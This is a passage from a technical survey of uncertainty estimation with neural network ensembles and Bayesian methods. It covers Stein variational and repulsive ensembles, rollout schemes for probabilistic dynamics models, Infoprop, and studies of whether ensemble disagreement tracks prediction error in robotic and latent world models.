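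A Stein mixture addresses that shortage differently. Each particle sets the parameters of a small distribution over the weights, so the spread within these distributions adds to the spread between particles. *Towards understanding Accelerated Stein Variational Gradient Flow* (2025) adds momentum to SVGD and reports lower error and higher likelihood than plain SVGD on Bayesian neural networks with 10 and 20 particles. These gains were measured after a fixed number of steps, so they may come from faster training and don't establish that the final variance is right.

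### Comparing functions instead of weights

Even if repulsion between weights works perfectly, the networks' predictions may not differ at all. In the earlier network with two ReLU units, the weights (1, 1, −1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1, 1) give the same function because they differ only in the order of the units. The two settings are 4 apart in weight space, so a kernel with h = 1 gives them a similarity of 0.0003, as if they were very different models.

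Function-space repulsion compares the networks' outputs instead of their weights. *On Stein Variational Neural Network Ensembles* (D'Angelo, Fortuin and Wenzel, 2021) describes several versions. One runs every network on a batch of inputs and computes the kernel from the average squared difference between their outputs. It then uses the gradients of those outputs with respect to the weights to convert the repulsion into weight changes.

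Different weight settings can produce identical outputs, so the kernel no longer guarantees convergence to the posterior in weight space. D'Angelo and his co-authors accept this because they care about the distribution over functions. They also warn that two networks with similar outputs may have very different weights, in which case the slope at one is a poor guide for moving the other.

The result can depend on which inputs are used to compare the particles. Suppose the engineer compares her two particles only on commands from her log, all of which are (1, 1). The kernel then depends only on w1 + w2, so nothing repels the particles along w1 − w2, and the prior pulls both to 0 in that direction. With h = 1, the variances are 0.226 for the tested command and 0 for the untested one. If she compares outputs at both (1, 1) and (1, −1), the average squared difference equals the squared distance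 between the weights, and the variances return to 0 and 1.10.

### Repulsion as Bayesian inference

SVGD averages slopes across particles, which can mislead when the particles are in different modes. D'Angelo and Fortuin (2021), in *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian*, let each member follow its own slope, as in a plain ensemble, and add only a repulsion. Each member moves by a small multiple of

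∇log p(w | D) − Σⱼ ∇k(w, wⱼ) / Σⱼ k(w, wⱼ)

where ∇ is the slope with respect to w. Their argument starts from an ideal update, ∇log p(w | D) − ∇log q(w), where q is the current distribution of the members. Following it steadily reduces KL(q || p), and the movement stops only when q is the posterior. A program can't calculate ∇log q from a handful of networks, so it estimates q by placing a copy of the kernel at each member and adding the copies together. The fraction in the update is the slope of the logarithm of that estimate. If the estimate becomes exact as the number of members grows, the ensemble converges to the posterior.

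Having many members is not enough by itself, because the estimate also blurs q by the width of the kernel. For a Gaussian posterior and infinitely many members, the forces balance when the members' variance in each direction is the posterior variance minus h. On the thrusters with h = 0.1, this gives a variance of 0.086 for the tested command and 1.8 for the untested one. With h = 1, all the members collapse to the mean and both variances are 0. The bandwidth must therefore shrink towards 0 as the ensemble grows. SVGD doesn't have this bias, since the exact posterior is a resting point for infinitely many particles at any fixed bandwidth.

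An ensemble of 5 or 20 networks is too small to realistically estimate a density over tens of thousands of weights. Working in function space can reduce the dimension to the number of outputs compared, but the result then covers only the chosen inputs. It also requires the gradient of the prior over functions, which has no formula for an ordinary weight prior, so D'Angelo and Fortuin approximate that too. Their theorem is therefore a sound reason to add repulsion, but its guarantee doesn't extend to ensembles of practical size.

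### Comparisons with plain ensembles

Liu and Wang's first network experiments used 20 particles and one hidden layer. SVGD had both lower error and higher log predictive density than probabilistic backpropagation, an earlier Bayesian training method, on nine of ten regression datasets. Liu and Wang did not compare SVGD with a plain ensemble.

D'Angelo and Fortuin made that comparison. In a regression with one input and two clusters of data, plain ensembles and ensembles with weight-space repulsion were overconfident in the gap between the clusters, while both function-space methods closely resembled Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. In a classification problem with two inputs, function-space SVGD was overconfident away from the data, but D'Angelo and Fortuin's own function-space ensembles were not.

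The image results are less clear. The table covers a 32-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, with images of house numbers used to test detection of unfamiliar inputs. One detection score uses the entropy of the averaged prediction, and the other uses disagreement between ensemble members. Higher scores are better for both.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Detection by entropy | Detection by disagreement |
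|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain deep ensemble | 85.6% | 0.049 | 0.843 | 0.736 |
| SVGD, weight space | 85.1% | 0.052 | 0.825 | 0.710 |
| SVGD, function space | 84.5% | 0.049 | 0.783 | 0.712 |
| Repulsive ensemble, weight space | 85.9% | 0.053 | 0.838 | 0.735 |
| Repulsive ensemble, function space | 84.9% | 0.044 | 0.791 | 0.758 |

Function-space repulsion made disagreement more informative, which a planner would want from an epistemic estimate. But it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the plain ensemble's entropy was still the best detector of unfamiliar images. The lower accuracy contradicts the paper's claim that all its repulsive methods improve on plain ensembles in accuracy and diversity. On clothing photographs, the function-space ensemble did better than the plain one on both detection scores and in accuracy (91.3% against 91.1%).

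*Simulation Priors for Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2025) still uses function-space SVGD, for its simplicity and good uncertainty estimates. It compares networks on a "measurement set" that can contain any inputs, so an engineer training a dynamics model can include commands that are missing from her log, as long as she knows in advance which ones the planner is likely to try.

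## Carrying uncertainty through a multi-step prediction

A planner needs an estimate of the model's uncertainty at the end of a rollout, in which each prediction starts from the one before. Two programs that use the same ensemble can compute the same uncertainty for one step but very different uncertainty after ten, because they differ in what they pass from one step to the next.

### Probabilistic ensembles as dynamics models

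Most later work builds on a design that Chua and colleagues call a probabilistic ensemble. Five networks are each trained with the Gaussian loss on their own bootstrap resample of the log. Each network outputs a mean and a variance for the change in state over one step. As in a deep ensemble, the variances estimate aleatoric uncertainty and the spread of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. Simpler designs leave out one or both of these estimates.

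| Dynamics model | Aleatoric uncertainty | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One network, mean only | no | no |
| One network, mean and variance | yes | no |
| Ensemble, means only | no | yes |
| Probabilistic ensemble | yes | yes |

A network's predicted variance can take arbitrary values on unfamiliar inputs, so Chua's group kept it between the lowest and highest values it had taken on the training data. This keeps the noise estimate plausible everywhere, but only disagreement between ensemble members can reveal that an input is unlike the training data.

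To plan, the program simulates 20 trajectories for each candidate action sequence and averages the predicted reward over them. It carries out only the first action of the best sequence, then plans again from the resulting state.

### Three ways to roll out an ensemble

Each simulated trajectory needs a rule for choosing which member predicts the next step.

- **Keep the member.** The trajectory picks one member at the start and uses it throughout.
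- **Redraw the member.** The trajectory picks a new member at random for every step.
- **Feed back the mean.** All members receive the ensemble's mean prediction as their next input, so they start every step from the same state.

Suppose a vehicle starts at position 0 and an ensemble has two members. One predicts a drift of +1 per step, the other predicts −1, and neither predicts any noise. If each trajectory keeps the same member throughout, half of them are at 10 after ten steps and half are at −10, so the variance is 100. If each trajectory picks a member at random at every step, each step has a variance of 1, and because the steps are independent, their variances add up to 10. If only the ensemble's mean is fed into the next step, the members start the tenth step from 0 and predict 1 and −1, so the variance is 1.

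| Steps | Member kept | Member redrawn | Mean fed back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 50 | 2,500 | 50 | 1 |

The first row is the same for all three, so a test on single steps can't distinguish them.

Chua's group also tried two methods that fit a Gaussian to the predictions at each step and draw new states from it. Both would give 10 in this example because they also resample the disagreement at every step.

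Keeping the member also keeps the two kinds of uncertainty separable, as Chua and colleagues point out. If both members also predict noise with a variance of 1 per step, then after ten steps, trajectories that share a member have a variance of 10 among themselves, which is aleatoric. The averages of the two groups are 10 and −10, which gives an epistemic variance of 100. Redrawing gives a total variance of 20, and the trajectories can't be sorted by member because nearly all of them have used both.

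### Why an unknown rule calls for one member

The vehicle's drift is constant, so if it is +1 on the first step, it is still +1 on the tenth. The engineer doesn't know the drift, and any error in her estimate repeats at every step and builds up. Redrawing the member at each step treats this repeated error as noise, so positive and negative errors mostly cancel. A redrawn trajectory reaches 10 only if the first member is drawn ten times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 1,024.

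Bayes' rule leads to the same conclusion. The posterior predictive for a whole trajectory of T steps is

p(s₁, …, s_T | D) = ∫ p(s₁ | s₀, a₀, w) · … · p(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}, w) · p(w | D) dw

The same weights w appear in every factor. Redrawing w at each step averages over w separately for each factor and then multiplies the results. This would be correct if the weights describing the vehicle changed at random from one step to the next.

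In the two-thruster example, suppose the engineer repeats one command ten times and wants the variance of the final velocity. Under the exact posterior, the weights contribute 10² times the one-step epistemic variance if she keeps the same draw throughout, but only 10 times if she redraws them at each step.

| Contribution to the variance after ten steps | Tested command | Untested command |
|---|---|---|
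| Noise | 10 | 10 |
| Unknown weights, kept for the whole rollout | 28.6 | 200 |
| Unknown weights, redrawn at each step | 2.9 | 20 |

For the untested command, the correct total variance is 210, which is a standard deviation of 14.5. Redrawing the weights at each step gives a total variance of 30, or a standard deviation of 5.5. An engineer with a perfect posterior could therefore still be badly overconfident because the rollout redraws the weights.

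The error can be large even in a system that tends to return to rest. Hewing, Arcari and colleagues (2019), in *On Simulation and Trajectory Prediction with Gaussian Process Dynamics*, simulated such a system, whose state shrinks by 5% per step and then receives noise and an unknown offset. An offset with a variance of 1 adds 400 to the long-run variance of the state if it stays constant, but about 10 if it is redrawn at every step. Dyro, Harrison and colleagues (2021), in *Particle MPC for Uncertain and Learning-Based Control*, warn that an unknown parameter typically leads to a wider range of outcomes if it stays fixed.

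Keeping the same ensemble member throughout a rollout allows its error to vary between regions. If the network predicts too much drift in one region and too little in another, its errors will partly cancel along a trajectory that crosses both. The rollout reproduces this cancellation because it uses the same function in both regions.

### Comparison with Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the outputs at any two inputs are correlated. The posterior for a single step has a closed form, but the distribution of a whole trajectory generally has no closed form, so programs usually chain one-step predictions. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025) points out that chaining neglects correlations between non-consecutive states, which is the same mistake as redrawing an ensemble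 member at each step.

An exact remedy is to draw the next state, add that simulated transition to the data, and update the Gaussian process before drawing the following state. In the two-drift example, a process restricted to constant drifts would predict +1 for every later step after a first step of +1. The computation grows with the cube of the number of steps. Hewing and colleagues also tried approximating each random function by a weighted sum of simple ones, which makes the computation grow in proportion to the number of steps. With ten simple functions, their results on small examples were almost indistinguishable from the exact ones, but they expect real applications to need hundreds or thousands of functions.

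Each network in an ensemble is a complete function, so using the same network at every step gives a consistent trajectory with no extra work. But five networks supply only five functions, while a Gaussian process can supply any number. The Gaussian process's variance is also more reliable away from the data. However, Gaussian processes become slow as the data and the number of state variables grow. In the 2018 experiments by Chua and colleagues, a Gaussian process slightly outperformed the probabilistic ensemble at swinging up a pole on a cart, a system with four state variables. It was too slow to run on the other tasks, which included a simulated robot arm and a running robot with 17 state variables.

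### Infoprop

Redrawing remains the usual way to roll out a probabilistic ensemble. Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues proposed an alternative called Infoprop in *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025). *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (2026) describes it again and also covers its use on hardware and in safe exploration. The group argues that redrawing produces too much spread. On a simple random walk, redrawn trajectories scattered much more widely than those of the real system.

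This result and the finding by Hewing's group of too little spread seem to contradict each other because the two groups were estimating different quantities. With the two drifts and a noise variance of 1 per step, the real vehicle's final positions would have a variance of 10 if the engineer ran it many times for ten steps. Her uncertainty about where the next run will end has a variance of 110, because she doesn't know the drift. Redrawing gives a variance of 20, which is wrong for both. Frauenknecht's group want the variance across real runs because they use rollouts as practice data for a controller, and that data should vary as the real vehicle does.

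Infoprop treats the members' predictions as noisy measurements of one true distribution. For a state that is a single number, let member e predict a mean μₑ and a noise variance σₑ². Each step of the rollout then works as follows.

1. Fuse the members' predictions, giving more weight to those with less predicted noise:

   σ̄² = 1 / (average of 1/σₑ²)

   μ̄ = σ̄² · (average of μₑ/σₑ²)

2. Measure the disagreement separately from the noise:

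   δ² = average of (μₑ − μ̄)²

3. Draw a provisional next state ŝ from a randomly chosen member. Then calculate the share of its variance that comes from the system's noise:

   K = σ̄² / (σ̄² + δ²)

4. Draw the actual next state from a Gaussian with mean μ̄ + K·(ŝ − μ̄) and variance (1 − K)·σ̄².
5. Add the entropy of that Gaussian to a running total. Stop the rollout if the entropy of this step exceeds a threshold κ₁ or the total exceeds a second threshold κ₂.

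For the two drifts, the fused mean is 0, and σ̄² and δ² are both 1, so K is ½. If the provisional state is 1.6, the program draws the next state from a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and variance 0.5. Provisional states have a variance of 2, so the variance of the next state is ¼ · 2 + ½ = 1. This variance includes only the predicted noise, not the disagreement, and after ten steps it grows to 10.

The program could get the same spread by drawing directly from the fused Gaussian, but it would then have no measure of how far to trust the result. The entropy in step 5 supplies one. It measures how uncertain the real system's next state remains once the model has produced ŝ, and the group interpret this as information lost by using the model. If the members agree exactly, K is 1, the next state is ŝ itself and no information is lost. Otherwise the 2025 paper calculates it in bits as

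H = ½ · log₂[2πe · (1 − K) · σ̄²] − log₂ Δ

where Δ is the width of the intervals into which one divides the state. With Δ = 0.1, the drifts of +1 and −1 lose 4.87 bits per step, while drifts of +0.1 and −0.1 lose 2.04.

In the 2025 experiments, the threshold κ₁ was the 99th percentile of H over the recorded transitions, and the threshold κ₂ was 100 times the 1st percentile. A rollout could therefore last about 100 steps if every step was as certain as the transitions at the 1st percentile. If κ₁ were 5 bits and κ₂ were 200 bits, the rollout would stop after 98 steps with the small drifts and after 41 with the large ones.

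Infoprop assumes that, in the region where the model is treated as reliable, the members do not understate the system's noise and are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero. For the two drifts, the members are unbiased only if the true drift is 0. If it is actually +1, the first member is right, but Infoprop's trajectories still centre on 0. After 41 steps the vehicle will be near 41, more than six standard deviations from the centre of the simulated positions. A lower κ₁ would stop the rollout sooner, but the running total depends only on how much the members disagree at each step. It is therefore the same whether their errors cancel or repeat, although repeated errors leave the prediction much further from the vehicle's position.

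Keeping the same ensemble member throughout a prediction assumes instead that the members are rival hypotheses, one of which may be right. This suits an engineer who wants to know how far off a plan could be. Infoprop suits her better if she needs realistic practice data and the members' errors do average out.

Frauenknecht and colleagues ran Infoprop for up to 100 steps on a simulated one-legged hopper, and its predictions stayed close to the real distribution of the state variables they plotted. Two earlier methods that redraw the ensemble member used rollouts of about ten steps. Controllers trained with Infoprop matched or beat those from the better earlier method on several tasks. But learning was unstable on a simulated humanoid, and stricter filtering on the hopper made learning less stable even though it gave the most accurate data. The group attribute the instability to the controller's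 training, because normalising the layers of its networks removed the instability on the hopper.

### How many members a planner needs

Most evidence on ensemble size dates from 2018 to 2021 and measures reward. In Chua and colleagues' 2018 comparison, probabilistic ensembles did best on every task except cart-pole. Single networks that predicted noise came next, slightly ahead of ensembles that predicted only means, and a single network without a noise estimate did worst. The choice of model mattered more than the rollout method, which made only a minor difference.

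The rollout methods could differ in their uncertainty and still produce that last result, because the planner averaged the reward over trajectories and replanned after every action. In the two-drift example, the average position is 0 under all three methods, so the average of a reward proportional to position would also be the same. A penalty equal to the squared distance from 0 would average 100 if the trajectories keep their members and 10 if they redraw them. A planner that scored only the fed-back mean would compute a penalty of 0.

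In *Learning Dynamics Models for Model Predictive Agents*, Lutter, Hasenclever and colleagues (2021) tested ensemble size on simulated systems, using the same member throughout each rollout. Larger ensembles increased reward, but only marginally beyond five members, and a single network could usually still do the task. For networks that predict only a mean, using an ensemble doubled the reward on the ball-in-a-cup task but added at most 20% on the other systems. Networks that also predict noise gained more from ensembling. The comparison didn't hold computation constant, so a single network with five times the computation might have closed part of the gap.

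Lutter's group also qualified the 2018 ranking. Networks that predict only a mean matched or outperformed those that also predict noise, once training penalised their errors several steps ahead. Because the simulators had no noise to learn, the group suggests that predicting a variance helps there mainly by making the model harder for a planner to exploit. All the models failed on a humanoid, for which the planner found actions that the model predicted would leave the figure floating in mid-air. In 2025, Frauenknecht's group used a probabilistic ensemble to control a humanoid despite the instability, but their simulated task was different and they trained a controller instead of planning each action.

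Dyro and colleagues compared planning using an ensemble with planning using just one of its networks, on a simulated quadrotor and a free-flying space robot. Each network predicted one trajectory from start to finish. Planning with the ensemble converged two to four episodes sooner, with a similar number of collisions during training. A third planner also used the ensemble but searched by random sampling instead of following gradients, and it did worse than the single network, so the search method mattered more here than having an ensemble.

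A five-member ensemble may be good enough for choosing actions but still estimate uncertainty poorly. The engineer's ensemble had a 26% chance of underestimating the one-step variance for the untested command by more than half. If each trajectory uses one member throughout, the chance is still 26% after ten steps, because the estimated and correct variances both grow by a factor of 100.

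## Does disagreement track a dynamics model's errors?

An engineer who uses disagreement to choose her next trial needs it to be larger for commands where the model's errors are larger. If she has to keep the vehicle a safe distance from a wall, she also needs it to indicate how large the error could be. An ensemble's disagreement can rank commands correctly even when it is a badly wrong estimate of the error's size.

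For the thrusters, cooling the whole posterior to T = 0.1 kept the two commands in the right order but made both variances ten times too small. Mean-field inference gave both commands the same variance, so it couldn't rank them.

Researchers usually measure ranking with Spearman's rank correlation. They sort the predictions once by disagreement and once by error, then correlate the positions. The result is 1 if the two orders match and about 0 if they are unrelated. Even a perfect uncertainty estimate scores below 1, because some very uncertain predictions turn out nearly right by luck. Multiplying every disagreement by ten leaves the rank correlation unchanged, so checking the size of the disagreement requires another measure, such as coverage. If the errors are Gaussian and every stated standard deviation is a tenth of what it should be, the share of outcomes within one stated standard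 deviation of the prediction falls from 68% to 8%.

### Six uncertainty scores against true error

Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compared six scores that programs subtract from the predicted reward to discourage risky actions. All six came from the same kind of probabilistic ensemble, so the comparison isolates the formula:

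- the largest noise estimate of any member
- the largest distance between two members' mean predictions
- the ensemble variance, which combines noise and disagreement by the law of total variance
- the ensemble standard deviation, its square root
- the variance of the log-probabilities that the members give to a next state drawn from one of them
- the KL divergence between one member's prediction and the combined prediction of the rest

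The tests used two simulated robots, a running "cheetah" and a one-legged hopper. In the transfer test, the group trained an ensemble on one controller's log and measured its errors on logs from other controllers. In the rollout test, they trained controllers inside the model with no penalty and picked five whose rewards the model greatly overestimated. They recorded these controllers' rollouts in the model, then set the simulator to each recorded state, applied the same action and compared the next states. This measures the model's one-step error in states where a controller exploits it.

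The table shows the rank correlation between each score and the squared error.

| Score | Cheetah, transfer | Hopper, transfer | Cheetah, rollouts | Hopper, rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest noise estimate | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between means | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Ensemble standard deviation | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
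| Variance of log-probabilities | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| Divergence from the other members | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The ensemble standard deviation did best, but the largest noise estimate did nearly as well. Since these simulators have no noise, the noise estimates must have reflected the networks' own errors. A score can therefore rank errors well even if it labels epistemic uncertainty as aleatoric. For the cheetah, every useful score did clearly worse on the rollouts than on the other controllers' logs, which is a problem for planning. Adding ensemble members did not reliably help, and the best number of members depended on the robot, the data and the score.

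The one-step error rose in spikes along a rollout and often fell again, so Lu and colleagues also tested the scores as spike detectors. With the largest 1% of errors counted as spikes, the ensemble standard deviation was higher at a spike than at an ordinary step 93% of the time. Its average precision, roughly the share of alarms that were correct, was 0.25, compared with about 0.01 for random alarms. The detector was therefore useful, but most of its alarms were false.

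The uncertainty scores were better at finding large errors than at finding states and actions far from the log. The ensemble standard deviation scored 0.90 at detecting the largest 10% of errors and 0.79 at detecting the farthest 10% of states and actions. A model can be accurate far from its data, and a good error score should stay low when it is. Testing whether a score detects unfamiliar inputs, as is usual for image classifiers, is therefore only a rough substitute for comparing the score with actual errors.

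### A quadruped model with the right ranking and the wrong size

A more recent study, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), tested whether disagreement matches the size of a model's errors as well as their ranking. It examined RWM-U, which extends the Robotic World Model of Li, Krause and Hutter, a recurrent network that learns to simulate a four-legged robot from recorded sensor data. RWM-U adds an ensemble of five predictors and penalises the reward where they disagree. Singh rebuilt the dynamics model, then tested the rebuilt versions and the trained network that the original group had released. The data were ten 20-second episodes at 50 steps per second, which Singh divided into 20 trajectories of 400 steps.

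Over 100 steps, the length of the method's own training rollouts, the released network's disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with its error. This figure pools all the steps of all the rollouts, which makes a high value easier to reach. Accumulated error tends to grow with the number of steps, so the step number alone would also rank the errors fairly well. Singh found that disagreement tracked error better than the step number did at every horizon from eight steps on. In a test on 70 shorter stretches of data, disagreement also tracked error better than the size of the model's predicted change in state, another score that needs no ensemble. Over whole trajectories, the linear test that Singh had specified in advance was inconclusive about whether disagreement was better than predicted change.

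The spread was far too small. Only 16% of the true values were within one standard deviation of the prediction after one step, and 4.6% after 100 steps, compared with 68% for a calibrated Gaussian. Reaching 68% would require multiplying the spread by 6.6 at one step, by 31 at 100 steps and by 42 at 368 steps.

### Why the spread was too small

One cause is that, in the rollouts Singh tested, the released code gives every member the ensemble's mean prediction as its next input. In the earlier example of two drifts, this kept the variance at 1 while the correct value grew to 100. When Singh let each member continue from its own predictions, coverage at 100 steps rose from 4.6% to 33%. This closed about three quarters of the gap between spread and error on a logarithmic scale. For example, an error 16 times the spread would become an error twice the spread. Singh did not test the scheme in the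 released program for training controllers, which uses one member for each simulated robot.

Separate rollouts can't explain the shortfall at one step, where no error has yet accumulated. The network's design may explain part of it. The five predictors are small output heads on one shared recurrent network, or trunk, so each member shares 89% of its parameters with all the others. The heads can disagree only about information that the trunk passes on. Suppose the engineer's ensemble had a trunk that reduced each command to a1 + a2, which is enough to fit her log. For the untested command, every head would receive 0. If the heads only multiplied this input by a weight, they would all predict 0, and the epistemic variance would be 0 instead of 2.

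To see how much the sharing worsens the results, Singh trained complete networks separately. The third column of the table gives the mean squared error at one step divided by the value that the spread implies. This ratio should be 1. The coverage figures are for predictions in which each member continues from its own previous predictions.

| Ensemble | Trajectories | Squared error relative to spread, one step | Coverage at 100 steps |
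|---|---|---|---|
| Released network, five heads | 20 | 174 | 33% |
| Rebuilt network, five heads | 4 | 7.6 | 46% |
| Rebuilt network, five heads | 20 | not measured | 42% |
| Five separate networks | 4 | 2.6 | 60% |
| Three separate networks | 20 | not measured | 48% |

With separate networks, the spread came closer to the size of the error but still did not match it. In the 20-trajectory comparison, separate networks reduced the ratio of error to spread at 100 steps by a factor of 1.8 and raised coverage by 6 percentage points, but they also had 3.5 times as many parameters as the shared design. When Singh matched the number of parameters, the gain was too small for the test to confirm, so the shared trunk may not be the only reason for the difference.

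### A loss that drives the noise estimate to zero

Each member of RWM-U also predicts a noise standard deviation σ. Li, Krause and Hutter read its low values as a sign that the robot's environment has little randomness. Singh traced them to the training loss instead. The released code doesn't use the Gaussian loss. It draws a random prediction μ + σ·z, where z is standard normal, and penalises its squared distance from the recorded outcome y. Averaged over z, the penalty is

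(μ − y)² + σ²

Whatever the outcome, this is lowest at σ = 0. The Gaussian loss, by contrast, is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error.

Singh checked this on synthetic data with known noise. With the implemented loss, the predicted noise was 22 times too small and did not track how the true noise varied across inputs. With the Gaussian likelihood, the predicted noise averaged 98% of the true level. In the released network, σ was 1,827 times smaller than the one-step error.

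This fault doesn't explain the lack of disagreement, because RWM-U calculates its penalty from the spread of the means and ignores σ. Correcting the loss did not increase the gain from training separate networks. But anyone who used this σ as the aleatoric part of a total variance would add almost nothing to that total. The error may be uncommon. Of 13 public code repositories that Singh inspected, ten had the same kind of noise output, and only one of those ten offered the faulty loss as an option.

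### Rescaling the spread afterwards

The factor by which the spread was too small grew from 6.6 to 42 with the horizon, so neither a single multiplier nor a heavier weight on the uncertainty penalty could correct it at every horizon. Singh therefore fitted a separate multiplier for each horizon, using nine episodes, and tested it on the tenth. The share of outcomes within one standard deviation was then within ten percentage points of the 68% expected from a Gaussian at every horizon. But at 100 steps, only 84% of outcomes fell within two standard deviations, instead of 95%. The errors include more extreme values than a Gaussian would, and a multiplier can't change the shape of the distribution.

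It is also unclear whether the released network had trained on these ten episodes, because no file records its training data. Singh therefore repeated the test with rebuilt networks on episodes that were not in their training data. Overall coverage at 100 steps was 67%, almost exactly right, but when Singh scored each combination of multiplier, test unit and horizon separately, only 72 of 180 were acceptably calibrated. The multiplier corrects the average, but individual episodes can still be far off, which is the same problem as good marginal coverage with poor conditional coverage.

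These results come from a preprint by one independent researcher, and they cover one robot with one gait on flat ground. Some comparisons use only four trajectories, too few for statistical significance whatever the result. Singh also didn't train a controller, so nobody yet knows how much the wrong scale harms RWM-U in use. Its developers never claimed that the spread was a calibrated interval, and a penalty can work with an uncalibrated score if the ranking is good. The 4.6% figure was measured on one released network and may not hold for other models. The effect of feeding back the mean, however, follows from the arithmetic of the rollout, so it should appear wherever ensemble members make errors that repeat.

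### Image-based models that return to familiar states

The quadruped model predicts sensor readings such as joint positions. Other dynamics models compress camera images into a short list of numbers, called the latent state. The network then predicts the next latent state and makes its rollouts entirely in latent space. In these models, disagreement can fail even to rank predictions by their error over a long rollout.

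In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested the recurrent latent model used in Dreamer, a reinforcement learning system. They trained five models with different seeds on each of four simulated tasks (swinging up a pole on a cart, and running or hopping with three robots). Five additional networks learned to predict the next latent state, and their disagreement served as the estimate of epistemic uncertainty. For each trained model, they chose the ten starting states with the least disagreement and the ten with the most, then ran 50-step rollouts from each.

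To measure the error, they trained a decoder to turn latent states back into body positions, then compared these with the positions the simulator produced from the same actions. Disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, even as the position error grew. In rollouts from unfamiliar states, it started high but quickly fell to the familiar level while the error kept growing. A version of the model with categorical latent states behaved similarly. For familiar starting states, predictions stayed accurate when they started from a new camera image at every step, so a poor decoder is unlikely to explain the growing error.

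Berger and colleagues' proposed explanation is that the model pulls unfamiliar states towards familiar ones. Imagine a vehicle coasting at a speed of 10, far above any speed in its log, and a model that wrongly halves the speed at each step. After five steps the model predicts a speed of about 0.3, while the real vehicle is still moving at 10. The log covers speeds near 0.3 well, so the ensemble members agree about what happens next. Their low disagreement correctly reflects how certain the next step from 0.3 is, but it doesn't measure whether the vehicle is at that speed.

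The evidence for this pull is weaker than the evidence for falling disagreement. It comes mainly from two-dimensional plots of selected rollouts, and the group describe the pull as an observation rather than a definitive finding. They contrast these rollouts with one from an ensemble that predicts body positions directly, which started from an unfamiliar state, became unstable and showed high uncertainty, but the two examples came from different versions of the simulated cheetah task. The five extra networks used to measure disagreement also only score states that the main model has generated, so their own errors never accumulate. Their disagreement would therefore probably miss accumulated error even without a pull towards familiar states, as it would when the mean is fed back.

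The fault also affects predicted rewards. Rollouts in the latent model predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. A trained controller does well in most of the states it often visits, so a rollout that drifts towards those states may predict too much reward.

### Doubt that accumulates along the rollout

Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lucid Dreaming for World Models*, claim a remedy for latent models with categorical states. Their Lucid World Model doesn't compare several predictions. It changes the network's output so that each prediction comes with an amount of evidence. For every possible category i, the network outputs a non-negative number eᵢ, and the doubt about the prediction is

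u = W / (W + S)

where S is the sum of all the eᵢ and W is a constant that represents the prior. Take W = 2 and two categories. Evidence of 99 for each gives a probability of one half and a doubt of 0.01. Evidence of 1 for each gives the same probability but a doubt of 0.5. Entropy can't tell these two predictions apart, just as it can't tell a coin known to be fair from one of unknown bias.

Fitting the data mostly determines how the evidence divides between categories, not its total. Wen and colleagues therefore add a penalty that shrinks the evidence towards 0. On recorded transitions, sharp predictions require some evidence, so fitting the data counteracts the penalty. Elsewhere no data counteract it, so the evidence should fall. How far it falls depends on how the network generalises, so the evidence is not a count of similar records.

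The model then converts the doubt u at each step into a trust of (1 − u)/0.99, which is 1 at the minimum doubt of 0.01, and multiplies these values along the rollout. If the doubt is 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 in the first three steps and 0.01 after that, the accumulated trust falls to 0.32 and stays there. This addresses one part of the fault in *Biased Dreams*, since returning to a familiar state doesn't restore the trust. But if the error keeps growing while the doubt stays at 0.01, the trust won't fall any further.

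Wen's group compared the doubt score with 17 other uncertainty scores on four existing latent models. In one test, they opened a sealed door in a maze and measured how often each score was higher for a view of the new room than for a familiar view. Guessing would give 0.5. The doubt score got between 0.77 and 0.96. An ensemble of complete Dreamer models got 0.21, so it usually rated the new room as less uncertain, perhaps because the walls there looked familiar.

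In another test, the group replaced the actions in a rollout with random ones. On the cheetah task with Dreamer, doubt rose to 2.33 times its normal level, while disagreement between latent predictors rose to only 1.04 times. These ratios are a poor way to compare scores, because squaring a score would roughly square its ratio without adding any information. The rollouts with random actions moved away from familiar states and did not return. Berger and colleagues instead used a trained controller, which may itself have steered the imagined robot back towards familiar movements.

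Only one of the main tests compared trust with actual prediction error. The group made rollouts of 15 steps, discarded the 20% of steps with the least trust and measured how much the average error of the rest fell. Discarding the latest steps instead reduced the error as much. When the group removed the effect of step number by comparing only steps at the same depth, discarding by trust still reduced the error on all three tasks, by up to 23%, while discarding by entropy barely reduced it on two of them. Trust therefore provides some information about error that the step number doesn't. Neither doubt nor trust is in the units of the error, so an engineer who needs to know how far off a predicted position might be would still have to calibrate them against real trajectories.

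### Ensembles and posterior samples on the same problem

The studies so far mostly compare scores or designs. A few others fit different inference methods to the same small dynamics problem, and they rank the methods differently.

Hoang and Ngo (2020), in *Bayes-Adaptive Deep Model-Based Policy Optimisation*, fitted a system with one input. Within ensembles of 5, 10 and 20 networks, the members made nearly the same prediction where there were no data, while predictions from samples drawn with stochastic gradient HMC, the mini-batch sampler with momentum, spread out there. The samples came from one chain, which started from a trained network and saved a new weight setting every 200 steps. Hoang and Ngo show this result only in a plot, with no measure of error or coverage, and they were proposing the sampling method for their own system. They also trained the ensemble members with a Gaussian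 prior on the weights, which acts as weight decay. Weight decay removed all disagreement about the thrusters, so it may have caused the agreement here too.

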